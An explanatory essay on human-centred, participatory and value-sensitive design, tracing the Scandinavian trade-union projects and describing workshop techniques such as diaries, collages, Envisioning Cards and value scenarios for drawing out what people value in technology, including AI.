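# Human-centred design and participatory workshops as ways of finding out what people value in technology

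## What are human-centred design, participatory design and co-design?

Human-centred design, participatory design and co-design are approaches to designing technology with the people who will use it or live with its effects. Researchers and designers developed them from the 1970s onwards, largely for workplace computers and consumer products, and some developers now apply them to AI. The approaches share many techniques and differ mainly in how much the people outside the design team get to decide.

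In a 1982 design session, for example, Scandinavian newspaper typographers and computer scientists planned the machines that would take over page make-up, the job of arranging text and pictures on a page. They used an empty cardboard box labelled "desktop laser printer". Such printers existed only in advanced research laboratories, and the typographers had never heard of them. But the box reminded them of the proof machine they had used in the days of lead type, and gave them the idea that it could come back in a better form. Pelle Ehn, who led the project, describes the session in *Scandinavian Design* (1992). He also describes a typographer doing page make-up at a mock-up of a future workstation. The typographer could tell the designers that the screen had to be bigger to show a full page spread, and could show them what "cropping a picture" meant by doing it.

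### Who decides

Human-centred design has an international standard, ISO 9241-210, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it there as an approach that aims to make interactive systems more usable by focusing on their use and applying knowledge of ergonomics and usability. ISO prefers "human-centred" to the older "user-centred" because the standard also covers effects on people who are not users, though it acknowledges that practitioners often treat the two terms as synonyms.

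ISO addresses the document to the people who manage design projects, and they make the decisions. ISO says users should be actively involved, which can mean taking part in the design, supplying data or evaluating proposals. A project whose users only answer questions and try out prototypes can therefore still count as actively involving them.

In participatory design, the people affected by a technology take part in decisions about its design. Its founders wanted to give workers power over the technology in their workplaces, and the term is still associated with that aim. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) describes it as bringing diverse voices into design to challenge power structures.

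Co-design means that designers and other stakeholders create a design together, through the whole process. It is close to participatory design, but Delgado and colleagues note that it typically lacks the explicit politics. It also tends to concentrate on a particular product, where participatory design may take on the whole organisation around the product. (Value-sensitive design, a related method, concentrates on identifying the values of everyone a system touches.)

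Sanders and Stappers (2008), in *Co-creation and the new landscapes of design*, distinguish two traditions by the role they give the user. In the "user as subject" tradition, which Americans led, trained researchers observe or interview largely passive users and ask for their opinions on other people's ideas. In the "user as partner" tradition, which northern Europeans led, users contribute expertise and help come up with ideas. Participatory design and co-design both belong to the partner tradition.

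People use these labels loosely. Sanders and Stappers treat co-design as a fashionable new name for something Europeans had practised for nearly forty years, and they place both traditions on a single map of "human-centred" design research. A project's label is therefore weak evidence of who made its decisions, so researchers grade projects separately on scales from consultation to ownership.

### The cycle in the ISO standard

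ISO divides human-centred design into four activities, which a team repeats as needed. Suppose a hospital wants a program to schedule nurses' shifts.

1. Understand and specify the context of use. The team finds out who the users are, what they are trying to do, what resources they have and what surroundings they work in, including the social and organisational surroundings. It writes profiles of the user groups, accounts of how the work goes at present, and personas (invented individuals who each stand for a kind of user). In the hospital this might bring out that nurses swap shifts informally, in ways the official rota doesn't show.
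2. Specify the user requirements. The team records what users need, derives requirements from those needs and settles the trade-offs where requirements conflict. A nurse's need to arrange childcare might become a requirement to publish shifts four weeks ahead.
3. Produce design solutions. These begin as scenarios of use and low-fidelity prototypes, meaning rough models in paper, card or sketches, and end as a working interface.
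4. Evaluate the design against the requirements. Users try it, or specialists inspect it. Monitoring continues after release, since some problems only show up in long use.

Depending on the results, the team may return to any of the earlier activities. If the nurses dislike a prototype, the cause may be a clumsy screen, a missing requirement or a mistaken understanding of how the ward works. According to ISO, the repetition is needed because nobody can specify every detail of an interactive system at the start. Many needs emerge only during development, partly because users become "better able to express their needs in response to potential solutions". The typographers' cardboard box likewise gave them something to respond to.

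ISO also sets out six principles that apply whatever process a company follows:

- The design rests on an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments.
- Users take part throughout design and development.
- Evaluation from the user's perspective drives and refines the design.
- The process is iterative.
- The design addresses the whole user experience, which is wider than ease of use.
- The design team combines the skills and perspectives of several disciplines.

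Users can take part throughout more easily in some projects than in others. When a company orders a custom-made system, the people who will work with it can evaluate proposals themselves. The users of a consumer product are scattered, and ISO accepts "appropriate representatives" in their place.

ISO reviewed and confirmed the 2019 text in 2025, so it is still current. It is a minor revision of the 2010 edition, with a clearer diagram, some added material on accessibility and editorial changes. ISO writes that the main ideas have not changed substantially since ISO 13407, a standard that preceded both editions.

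Many designers know a simpler picture of the process, the "double diamond", which a team at Britain's Design Council drew up in 2003 and 2004 (Design Council, *History of the Double Diamond*). Each diamond widens as the team explores and narrows as it chooses. In the first, the team studies people's needs (Discover) and settles on a definition of the problem (Define). In the second, it tries out several solutions (Develop) and prepares one for launch (Deliver).

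### The Scandinavian trade-union projects

Participatory design has a much more combative origin than the ISO standard. In the 1970s managers were bringing computers into Scandinavian factories to plan and control work, and unions feared that their members would lose skills, influence and eventually jobs. Employers had already run experiments in redesigning work, but Ehn argues that in Sweden local managers controlled most of these and used them mainly to solve problems with recruitment, absenteeism and efficiency. Ehn and his colleagues openly took the workers' side and rejected the idea that conflicts at work are misunderstandings that good analysis can clear up.

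In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to start its own research, and worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard. Under the original, conventional plan, two researchers and two union officials would investigate computer-based planning systems, and local unions at four workplaces would act as reference groups. This plan failed because the union members could not apply the findings to their daily business in the factories. The project then reversed the roles, so that the local unions picked the problems and the researchers assisted them. Groups of union members met for two or three hours at least twice a week, started from problems that every worker knew, and prepared proposals between meetings.

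Some of the project's findings were quite technical. In *Participatory Design that Matters*, Bødker and Kyng (2018) give the example of a factory where a new production planning system would inevitably have led to more overtime because of how its makers had built it. Workers could enter data at the shop-floor terminals but not retrieve any, so they could not look up the state of production.

The best-known result was a series of "data agreements" between unions and employers. A local union signed the first in 1974, and a national agreement followed in April 1975. The national agreement required management to tell shop stewards about new computer systems before putting its decisions into effect, in language non-specialists could follow, and to give them access to the documentation. Workers also elected "data shop stewards" to deal with such systems. Norwegian law still contains a right of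 this kind. Under section 4-2 of the Working Environment Act, employees and their representatives "shall take part in designing" the systems for planning and performing their work (Lovdata's English version, *Act relating to the working environment, working hours and employment protection, etc*, 2005).

DEMOS, a Swedish project that began in 1975, worked with unions at a newspaper, a metal factory, a department store and a locomotive repair shop in Örebro. The repair shop is the most instructive case because management had already invited the union to participate. The State Railways wanted to introduce a planning system called ISA-KLAR. Project groups, each with at least one union representative, interviewed the repair workers about their jobs and split the jobs into tiny steps. The computer then produced instructions such as "crawl into position" and "remove cotter pin".

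After two years of this the union turned to DEMOS, and in March 1976 it set up its own investigation with 14 participants. At first the union only wanted the researchers to check the timings of the tasks, but in discussion the union and the researchers agreed that the bigger issue was whether the system would take the skill out of the work. Ehn judged the union's chances of influencing the design through the official project groups "more or less illusory", because how the shop should plan its work was never on the agenda.

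The union's investigators concluded that ISA-KLAR had to stop until the two sides agreed on its design and use, and management officially accepted this conclusion. New planning groups followed, each with two repair workers, a supervisor and a production technician, and in practice the repair workers did the designing. They proposed that every worker should learn the whole job, from dismantling to final installation, and that teams should plan their own work. The union later demanded the right to approve design methods. It also demanded that the cost of any new system include money for independent investigations.

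It is hard to tell how much of this lasted, because Ehn's team did no long-term evaluation. He cites a 1988 report that credits the union's perspective and the collective agreement, but also a real dialogue with management. By then the repair shop had a new director whose views largely overlapped with the union's. A 1977 Swedish act required employers to negotiate before major changes in production, but left the final decision to them if the talks failed.

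In the early projects, unions also often had no good alternative to negotiate for, because the systems on the market had management's priorities built into them. UTOPIA, the project with the cardboard printer, was an attempt to build one. It began in 1981 with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, and five graphic workers took part alongside researchers in Stockholm and Aarhus. The researchers first tried interviews and diagrams of information flows, with little success. The work went better when the researchers and workers visited workplaces and suppliers together, spent more time learning about each other's trade, and started using mock-ups.

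UTOPIA failed as a product. Several newspapers tested its system, TIPS, but the supplier ran short of capital and sold the rights to a company with other interests. The project did more for the union's bargaining position. *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011), a historian's account of the project, points to the requirement specifications that UTOPIA published in 1983. These set out what workers should demand of new technology, and unions used them in collective bargaining. Lundin also cites an observer who noted in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupation to a considerably greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. A project of about fifteen people could hardly have caused that difference. Sweden had strong unions, a friendly government and a state research institute whose official aims included democracy at work, and Lundin doubts that UTOPIA could have happened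 without this support.

### How co-design spread without the politics

UTOPIA's methods were much more successful than its software. Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, former members of the project, wrote in *Co-operative Design* (2000) that early user involvement with prototypes had become a standard to which most developers "pay at least lip service". They admitted that they had become "more of designers than of politicians". Bødker and Kyng connect this change to the decline of the unions. The original programme needed unions strong enough to press workers' interests, while the techniques needed only willing participants.

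Co-design then found new supporters in business and marketing, who Sanders and Stappers say are its best-known advocates. For them, it can mean anything from developing products with customers to letting customers choose the colours of their shoes on a website. Some work only with "lead users", a small, carefully selected group who have already found new ways of doing things. Sanders and Stappers doubt that such people can speak for the majority.

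Bødker and Kyng object that much present-day participatory design deals with small matters, such as products that users like, and that participants often find it a tiresome addition to their normal work. Ehn had already reported in 1992 that most users in the union projects found design work boring, sometimes to the point of dropping out. He wanted the sessions to be more fun. Bødker and Kyng suspect that, at least in some projects, participants are bored because the goals do not matter enough to them.

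Looking back at UTOPIA in 2000, Bødker and colleagues observed that the projects influenced laws and agreements in the early 1980s, when the unions were at their strongest, but that the work itself "did not really become more 'rewarding'". Production later changed in the direction the unions had wanted, after the unions had weakened and with top management in favour. Participation may have helped make this possible, but it was not enough by itself.

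### Two reasons for participation

People who favour participation give two reasons for it, which Delgado and colleagues call instrumental and normative. The instrumental reason is that it produces better results. The normative reason is that people affected by a technology have a right to a say in it, whatever the results.

ISO justifies human-centred design almost entirely by its practical benefits: higher productivity, lower support costs and a better chance of finishing projects on time and within budget. It comes closest to recognising a right when it notes that employers and suppliers have legal duties to protect users' health and safety. The Scandinavian researchers argued for participation both as a right and for its practical benefits. Ehn thought that skilled users make for better products, but he also regarded democratic participation as an end in itself.

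Delgado and colleagues point out that better results might mean results that reflect what stakeholders value, or results that bring the designers more profit or legitimacy, and that these can conflict. For example, a planning system might make a repair shop faster by taking away decisions that the repair workers value making. Anyone who wants to test the instrumental reason therefore has to choose how to measure results first.

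Once researchers have a measure of how good a system is, they can test the instrumental claim that participation improves design by comparing systems that teams designed with and without participants. If the hospital's shift program turned out no better for having nurses in the design sessions, that would count against the instrumental case for holding such sessions. It would not weaken the argument that nurses should have a say over a program that sets their shifts. A large improvement would give the hospital a good reason to invite the nurses, but would not show that it was obliged to.

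Evidence can still show whether people who were promised a say got one. The union representatives in Örebro, for example, had seats in management's project groups but very little influence over ISA-KLAR. Someone who believes in a right to participate will conclude that the railway failed to respect it, but that belief has to come from a moral or political argument.

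## What is a value, and why does it have to be drawn out?

*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006) defines a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Its examples range from friendship and clean air to morning tea.

The word "value" overlaps with several others that designers use. An example that shows the differences is a camera system that lets a man at his office check on his elderly mother, who lives alone.

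A need is something a person requires for some purpose. The mother needs someone to notice quickly if she falls. A camera, an alarm button or a daily visit from a neighbour can meet that need. The choice between them depends partly on her values, since the button gives her more privacy and the neighbour gives her company.

A preference is a choice between particular options. A woman might prefer a camera in the hall to one in the bedroom, for example. Values are more general. Steinert finds that theories in sociology and psychology converge on treating them as abstract goals that are not specific to one situation. If she values privacy, that will affect where she wants the camera, who may open her letters and what her doctor may tell her son. The same preference can come from different values. She might refuse the bedroom camera because it is intrusive or because its light keeps her awake,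 and a designer who only records the refusal won't know whether removing the light would help.

An ethical principle is a claim about how people ought to act, for example that nobody should film a competent adult at home without her consent. Someone who accepts this principle will apply it whether or not a particular mother minds her son's camera. Values, as Friedman and colleagues use the word, are things people actually care about, and some of these are objectionable. The son may value knowing exactly who his mother sees, and the principle would give designers a reason not to help him find out.

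### Why direct questions yield little

One way to discover the mother's values is to ask her. Friedman and colleagues see some merit in this because it lets people describe an issue in their own terms. But they warn that it often falls short, mainly because people have ideas about many aspects of a topic on which they "cannot directly reflect". For example, someone can immediately feel that a camera is intrusive without being able to say what privacy is.

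They suggest asking instead about a hypothetical situation, an everyday event or something the person has just done, and then asking why. In their invented example, an older person dislikes a video monitoring system. Asked why, she says she doesn't mind her family knowing that she has visitors, so that they don't worry about her being alone, but she doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. Asked why again, she says she might have a new friend, which is none of their business. Her first answer reveals a conflict between her family's wish to know that she is well and her wish to control what they learn. Her second shows what privacy means to her. If a questionnaire had asked her to rate the importance of privacy, she would probably have ticked "very important", and the designers would not have learned that a system reporting only "someone is visiting" might suit everyone. Workshop techniques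 also give people something concrete to react to.

What a value means also depends on who people are and where they are. Friedman and colleagues mention that Inuit families living in an igloo have no separate rooms but have conventions that protect some forms of privacy. *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design* (2018), a master's dissertation from Edinburgh, argues that moral concepts have clear central cases and uncertain edges, where everyday moral problems tend to fall. A hidden camera in the mother's bathroom plainly violates her privacy, but a sensor that logs how often she opens the fridge is harder to judge. She may not know what she thinks of the sensor until her son rings to ask why she skipped lunch.

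People often notice a value only when something threatens it. The union at the Örebro repair shop, for example, took up the issue of skills only after the new planning system had put them at risk. Friedman and colleagues observe that unexpected values and conflicts often emerge once a system is in use, and they advise designers to keep the software flexible enough that they can change it in response.

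Interviews, like other methods that ask people about their values, assume that values are mental preferences people have and can report. *Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* raises a more radical doubt about this assumption. It analyses what designers do when an interviewer asks about their values, and treats each answer as something a person does in a conversation. On this view, a son who tells an interviewer that his mother's independence matters most to him is also presenting himself as a good son. This is a reason to compare what people say with what they do, which Friedman and colleagues also recommend.

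### Value-sensitive design

Batya Friedman and others at the University of Washington began developing value-sensitive design in the early 1990s to handle values throughout a design project. It combines three kinds of investigation, which a team repeats, using each to correct the others.

In **conceptual investigations**, researchers ask who is affected, which values are at stake, what exactly those values mean and how to weigh them against each other. Friedman and colleagues, for example, treat trust as a relationship between people, in which I trust you if you could harm me and I believe that you won't. They contrast this with *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 American report that used the word for systems that work correctly, securely and reliably. The difference matters because the camera could be trustworthy in the report's sense even if the mother had good reason to distrust the person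 watching.

**Empirical investigations** use interviews, surveys, observation or experiments to study how the people involved understand the values and which value they put first when two conflict.

**Technical investigations** study the technology itself, to see which values its features support or hinder. For instance, office video systems that show colleagues a blurred picture give more weight to privacy, while those that show a sharp one give more weight to knowing who is in. They can also involve building something new to support a value.

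An early project on web cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors, combined all three. The team first broke informed consent down into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. It then used them to judge how two leading browsers had handled cookies between 1995 and 1999. Both had improved, but in 1999 they still accepted every cookie by default without telling new users. The team built better controls into another browser, Mozilla, and evaluating these led it to add a sixth criterion, "minimal distraction". People who are constantly asked for consent stop paying attention and accept or refuse by rote, so asking too often undermines informed consent. The empirical work had changed the researchers' definition of informed consent.

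The method also distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected without using it. The son is a direct stakeholder in the camera system. If his mother never operates it, she is an indirect stakeholder, as are her visitors and cleaner. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerised medical records, whose designers often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but had too little regard for patients' privacy.

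One of their own studies shows what a team can miss by looking only at users. The researchers put a large screen in an office, showing a live view of the plaza outside, to find out whether it would bring some of the benefits of a real window. The people crossing the plaza did not know that they were on display. The team surveyed 750 of them and interviewed another 30. More women than men were concerned about the invasion of their privacy, whether the picture went to a nearby office or to Tokyo, and whether one person or millions would see it. The researchers also asked the people watching the screen some of the same questions. Men in the plaza were more worried about where the images might go than men in the office were, while women's answers did not differ between the two places. If the researchers had studied only office workers, they would have measured effects on health, mood and creativity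 but understated the men's concern.

Almost anyone can count as an indirect stakeholder, so Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to people the system affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat. This still leaves a lot to the team's judgement, and critics have complained that the method gives little guidance on identifying stakeholders.

To help teams notice values, Friedman and colleagues provide a list of thirteen that technology often affects:

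- human welfare
- ownership and property
- privacy
- freedom from bias
- universal usability, meaning that everyone can use the technology successfully
- trust
- autonomy
- informed consent
- accountability
- courtesy
- identity
- calmness
- environmental sustainability

They describe the list as an aid to thinking and say that it is incomplete and that some of the values overlap. For the camera, the designers might see "calmness" on the list and ask whether constant alerts would make the son more anxious. Even so, much of the argument about value-sensitive design has been about this list.

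### Starting from a list or from people's lives

The best argument for a list is that if people can't readily say what they value, somebody has to know what to look for. A list can also draw attention to the interests of people whom nobody is likely to interview, such as the mother's visitors. Friedman and colleagues also believe that some values, though by no means all, are universal, an empirical claim they base on psychological and anthropological research. A value seems to vary between cultures when it is described as particular acts, but looks shared when it is described more abstractly. The Inuit example is meant to show both, since the need for some privacy is common but the use of walls to provide it is not.

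In *Values as Lived Experience* (2009), Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche objected to this way of working, arguing that a team that arrives with a ready-made list of values risks overlooking others that matter in the place it is studying. They wanted designers to discover values by closely studying people's lives, and complained that the method offered too little guidance on how to do this. In the camera project, a researcher who came to talk about privacy might never hear that the mother enjoys her son's Sunday visits and fears that the camera will replace them.

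Supporters of the method have answered the complaint about guidance with *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017), which describes fourteen methods, including several for drawing out values. Even with better interview and sketching techniques, a list of values may still steer what researchers ask and hear.

Some of the criticism came from Alan Borning, a co-author of the 2006 account. In *Next steps for value sensitive design*, Borning and Michael Muller (2012) wrote that the theory "overclaims". They proposed softening its position on universal values and putting its lists in context. They also wanted publications to let readers hear more from the participants and to make clearer where the researchers were speaking for themselves. These changes would keep the lists but make it easier to see who had drawn them up.

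Friedman's position has shifted too. In *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Cociancig and Heuer (2026) trace it from a vaguely permissive view of universal values in 2003 to the firm claim of 2006, and then to a 2019 book in which Friedman and David Hendry decline to give a definitive answer.

Cociancig and Heuer also reviewed 37 studies that applied value-sensitive design to AI systems, and recorded whether each value came "top-down", from the literature or the researchers' own outlook, or "bottom-up", from observation of the people concerned. Autonomy appeared in 17 studies, privacy in 15 and universal usability in none. Most of the thirteen values came top-down more often than bottom-up, although autonomy and trust were fairly balanced. Cociancig and Heuer conclude that the studies show no significant general preference for either direction.

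Most values turned up by both routes, which Cociancig and Heuer take as a sign that researchers and users agree on what is relevant. I am more cautious, because a researcher with autonomy on her list is likely to ask about it, and people will usually have something to say.

As a compromise, they suggest that researchers draw up value lists for particular contexts or sectors. The studies they reviewed give some idea of what these might contain. Autonomy appeared in five of the seven healthcare studies, and safety in three of the four transport studies. Transparency and autonomy each appeared in four of the five studies on public services. Neither safety nor transparency is on the original list under that name, though "human welfare" includes physical well-being. A transport designer would probably find a list with safety at the top more useful than a general one that includes values such as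 courtesy.

The numbers are too small to build such lists on, and they reflect what researchers chose to study, which may differ from what passengers or patients care about most. Cociancig and Heuer warn that sector lists may add little unless they come with usable technical advice. It can also be unclear which sector a product belongs to. The camera is partly a healthcare device and partly a consumer gadget, and it is also part of a family relationship. Designers working from a healthcare list might well think about the mother's autonomy, but they would be less likely to learn about the Sunday visits.

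### Treating values as hypotheses

In *Values as hypotheses*, JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves (2015) follow the philosopher John Dewey in treating a value as a hypothesis about what a situation calls for, which designers can confirm only by acting on it. They reject an assumption that both sides of this argument tend to share, that a team should first understand people's values and then apply them to the design. They also deny that moral values are either unchangeable truths or merely the local preferences of individuals and groups.

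Their reason is that the same value can be a good guide in one design and a bad one in another. In JafariNaimi's summary of the argument, a given value may be "both valuable and not valuable". Suppose the camera team concludes that the mother values privacy, so it blurs the picture. Her son can no longer tell whether she looks well and starts ringing six times a day, which she finds more intrusive than the camera. The team has learned that blurring the picture was the wrong way to serve privacy in this family, and perhaps that another value matters more here. Nobody had misunderstood the word "privacy", and more interviews about it beforehand might not have helped.

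The cookie project fits this account fairly well, since its team only found out that consent requires minimal distraction by building the controls and evaluating them. The account also fits the observation that technology can change people's values. Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, takes up an older theory by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which societies acquire, abandon and redistribute values, with technology as one of the causes. A family that has lived with a camera for five years may think about privacy differently than it did at the start, and a list of values from the first interview would then be out of date.

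Someone who favours lists can reply that hypotheses have to come from somewhere, and that thirteen common values are a reasonable source. Testing also burdens the people who live with the failed versions. A family can recover from too many phone calls more easily than from a leaked video. Testing also requires teams to keep revising their designs, and there is little sign that they do. Of the 37 AI studies that Cociancig and Heuer reviewed, only one reported repeating any phase of the work.

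A test also needs a standard of success. If the son is delighted with the sharp picture but his mother has stopped inviting her friend round, the team can observe both facts and still have to decide whether the camera is a success.

### Whether people's values are right

In *What values in design?* (2011), Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that a definition as wide as "what people consider important" fails to distinguish moral values from mere preferences. She also argued that designers who study what stakeholders care about and then build it in risk inferring what ought to be from what is. A survey might find that most adult children with such cameras want to know who visits their parents. That would tell us what the children want, but it would not show that the company should tell them, and neither would a second survey in which the parents said they had got used to it.

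Friedman and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accept that "is" does not imply "ought", and although their definition is broad enough to include morning tea, they concentrate on values that bear on fairness, justice, welfare and virtue. But their method has no rule for deciding which of the stakeholders' wishes qualify. Researchers using it on AI have also counted efficiency and reliability as values, and Cociancig and Heuer find it unclear how to weigh these functional values against moral ones like accountability.

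Jacobs and Huldtgren conclude in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (2018) that people who use the method need to add an ethical theory to it. Designers could then justify supporting one stakeholder's wish and refusing another's by more than how many people share each wish.

One reply is that this asks too much of a design method. Brey (2009) classes value-sensitive design as an approach within computer science and not within ethics, which leaves designers free to bring their own ethics to it. Friedman and Hendry defend the openness in their 2019 book on the grounds that moral theory is full of disagreement, and count it as an advantage that people can adapt the method. Aimee van Wynsberghe, for example, combined it with care ethics to study robots in healthcare. (Some later exercises avoid the choice by taking participants through several ethical theories in turn.)

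Friedman and Hendry also commit the method to human well-being, justice and dignity. This partly answers the objection, but values this broad can still conflict. The camera may well improve the mother's well-being by getting help to her sooner after a fall, and still offend her dignity every day.

Adding a theory may also change less than its advocates hope. Only two of the 37 AI studies took their values from an explicit ethical theory. According to Cociancig and Heuer, doing so in practice only replaces the original list of values with another and ranks them. The ranking is useful, because a team needs one when values conflict. But somebody still has to choose the theory, and if the designers choose it alone, they may overrule the mother about her own home while trying to protect her autonomy.

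A team can at least be open about which values it has chosen itself. *About VSD*, from the laboratory behind value-sensitive design, tells designers to distinguish their own values from those the technology explicitly supports and from those of the stakeholders. The developers of UrbanSim, a program that simulates how a city might grow under different policies, did something like this. They committed themselves to fairness, accountability and democracy, but left users to decide whether they cared more about, say, walkable neighbourhoods or space for businesses, and to judge the simulated futures accordingly.

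The camera company could likewise decide in advance that the system will never film anyone without their consent, and let each family settle the rest. It would have to defend that rule with an ethical argument, because interviews could only show how many families agreed with it.

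## How does a workshop get people to express what they value?

A values workshop usually brings a small group together for two or three hours to do exercises about a technology and talk about the results. The work before and after the meeting often takes much longer. For a study of how men experience shaving, two researchers spent two weeks preparing, participants did tasks at home for a week, the group sessions took another week, and the researchers spent two more weeks analysing and presenting the results.

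*Contextmapping* (Sleeswijk Visser, Stappers and colleagues, 2005), a practical guide to such workshops, describes the shaving study. It draws on more than a hundred projects at Delft University of Technology and in industry, on everyday subjects such as pet food and paper towels. The guide was meant to help designers understand the memories, feelings and hopes that surround a product. Researchers have since used much the same approach to study what people value in AI.

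### Recruiting and grouping

Sleeswijk Visser and colleagues recommend groups of four to six. Three people have fewer experiences to compare, and the facilitator, who leads the session, can't pay attention to everyone in a group larger than six. Some people also don't turn up. An agency recruited ten men for the shaving study, five for each of two sessions, but only four came to each.

The mix of people also affects what they say. Someone who connects ideas easily can encourage the rest to say more, but a group of such people tends to discuss abstractions and neglect their own experience. Product designers make difficult participants because they start solving the problem. One dominant person can decide what a whole group talks about, which is a reason to run at least two sessions.

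Some organisers group people with similar backgrounds so that they share a vocabulary, while others mix them to get more varied views. Friends or relatives who attend as a pair feel at ease and may reveal things about each other. Attending together could be a problem for the mother and son with the camera, since she would be unlikely to mention her new friend while he sat beside her. A session on her own would give her more privacy, although some people find individual sessions feel like a psychological test.

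Before the participants arrive, the researchers write down what they expect to find. A team studying shaving drew a map of everything it thought might matter, including the lighting. The men hardly mentioned lighting but talked about the mirror, because shaving was the only time they looked closely at their faces, and some felt confronted with their ageing. Without the map, many of the findings would have seemed obvious in hindsight.

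### Preparatory tasks

Participants then spend one or two weeks on small tasks at home, usually for five or ten minutes a day. They might take photographs, fill in a workbook or keep a diary. The tasks are meant to help them notice things they normally do without thinking, so that they have something to talk about when they meet.

The men in the shaving study kept a diary about "body care" for five days, noting what they did and using stickers to mark when they felt attractive or unattractive. They also drew a map of their bathroom. One man realised from his diary that he felt uncomfortable in public on the first day without shaving, and avoided people where he could. On the following days he liked his beard and felt good, though he never let it grow for more than five days. If an interviewer had asked him whether he liked being clean-shaven, he could have truthfully answered yes or no, but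 neither answer would have shown how his feelings changed as his beard grew.

The wording of a task affects how much people write. According to Sleeswijk Visser and colleagues, someone asked which sports they do will probably answer "swimming and tennis". If they get an empty box labelled "the sports I like", with "the ones I do now" in the middle, they will write more and start to think about why they gave some of them up. If the tasks are too close to the subject of the workshop, participants may arrive with ready-made answers. This is why the diary for a workshop on shaving was about body care.

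Participants who keep a preparatory diary bring their material to a session and explain it, so they can correct a designer who has misread a photograph. Cultural probes, which Gaver, Dunne and Pacenti introduced in 1999, are packages of cameras, postcards and odd questions that look similar to these diaries, but designers use whatever participants return as inspiration.

Sleeswijk Visser, Stappers and Sanders (2026), in *Two decades of contextmapping*, report that students still confuse the two. The three researchers have helped to teach these techniques to more than 5,000 people, and they often see students make the materials so beautiful that participants are afraid to spoil the page with their handwriting. Students also ask for a ready-made kit to reuse, although working out what will suit a particular group is an essential part of the job.

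### Opening prompts, cards and stories

Sessions usually begin with something easy. In a Delft study about being let into secure buildings, participants introduced themselves by explaining their bunches of keys. Questions about the future usually come last, because people find it easier to say what they want after talking about what they already have.

In *Applying a Virtual World Café Method for Participatory Design of AI Systems*, Corrigan-Kavanagh, Plumbley and Frohlich (2025) describe an online workshop about AI that recognises household sounds. They first asked participants which sounds they heard at home and whether they found them pleasant, then what they would ideally hear, and only then what imaginary technology would make that possible. If they had started with the technology, people who knew nothing about sound recognition would have had little to say.

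Another way to help non-specialists is to start a story for them to finish. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops at the University of Southampton about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. In one exercise, participants imagined waking up to find that something "extraordinary" or "awful" had happened with their agent, and had to say what it was. They could do this without understanding agents or defending an opinion about them. Their answers could still reveal different worries, as one person might say the agent had emptied her bank account and another that it had been writing to her sister.

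But a prompt like this calls for either a triumph or a disaster. Schneiders and colleagues complain that the media offer only doom or utopia, yet the two adjectives in their own prompt may have encouraged participants to think in the same extremes. They also began with a short introduction to AI so that everyone, from law students to retirees, would understand the terms. They worry that this nudged people towards the views of a computer science department. They don't think a neutral introduction is possible, so they recommend that researchers stay aware of their own biases and try to limit the nudging.

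Researchers can also lead people in subtler ways. Experienced designers on the Delft courses had to make an effort not to steer participants towards solutions the designers already had in mind.

Envisioning Cards help people consider matters they might not raise on their own. The current deck, *Envisioning Cards* by Friedman, Nathan and colleagues (2024), has 42 cards in five suits: Stakeholders, Time, Values, Pervasiveness and Multi-lifespan. Each card has a title and a picture on one side and a short design activity on the other. One card, about indirect stakeholders, could lead the camera's designers to think of the mother's visitors. Another, about people using a technology for purposes its designers never intended, might prompt them to ask whether the son would use the camera to check on the cleaner. The first edition came out in 2011. According to *About VSD*, people have used the cards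 to explore how mobile phones could keep homeless young people safe and to help design health care systems in East Africa.

A value scenario does something similar with a story set years ahead, when the technology has become common. It includes people who never chose to use the technology, whereas an ordinary design scenario follows one person using one feature. A scenario about the camera might describe a street where every older person has one and neighbours have stopped calling round. Researchers can write the scenario and ask participants for reactions, or participants can write it, as homeless young people did in a project on phones and safety. Researchers learn more about participants' fears from stories the participants write, but those stories may leave out the indirect and long-term effects that the technique is meant to cover.

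As with a ready-made list of values, whoever writes the cards or the scenario has partly decided what the group will discuss.

### Making things

After the opening, participants usually make something. In the shaving study, they made collages about where they shaved and how they felt before, during and after shaving. The general instruction is to use the materials to express how you feel about an experience, in any way that makes sense to you. Participants spend 15 or 20 minutes on this, and then each person explains the result to the group.

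Workshops ask people to make things because people know more than they can say. Sleeswijk Visser and colleagues argue that interviews and observation uncover what people can put into words and what they visibly do. It is harder to reach tacit knowledge, which people can act on but can't readily express (such as how a kitchen routine fits together), and latent needs, which people are not yet aware of. Making a collage or a model helps people recall their experiences in small steps, and they become more aware of those experiences as they look for a way to show them. When they explain what they made, they have more to say than they did at the start.

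Making also lets people try out things that don't exist yet. Sanders and Stappers (2014) observe in *Probes, toolkits and prototypes* that designers used to make things to give shape to the future, and that designers and non-designers now also make things together to make sense of it.

The Delft researchers found that a prepared set of about a hundred pictures and a hundred words worked better than magazines. They once handed out magazines, expecting to give people more freedom, but participants didn't know where to start and some began reading the advertisements. The best pictures are ambiguous. Three men in the shaving study used the same image for different reasons, one because he shaves in the evening and dives into bed feeling clean, one because he feels sharp after shaving, and one because he shaves before going to work as a swimming teacher.

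Later exercises can be stranger. In the last exercise of one workshop on shaving, men received a box of objects such as a wine opener, a telephone and a cup, and had to imagine how Martians would shave with them. This was meant to help them think beyond the razors they already knew. Participants in another study said the exercises became abstract too quickly and they would have liked more steps in between.

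Low-fidelity prototypes are more useful once there is a design to discuss. In a study of security for implanted heart devices, researchers showed patients models of possible safeguards, including a bracelet with a password on it and a tattoo of the password in ink visible only under ultraviolet light. The models were deliberately crude, to suggest that the design could still change. Most people would probably tell an interviewer that they want their pacemaker to be secure, but some would still refuse a tattoo, and the researchers could then ask why.

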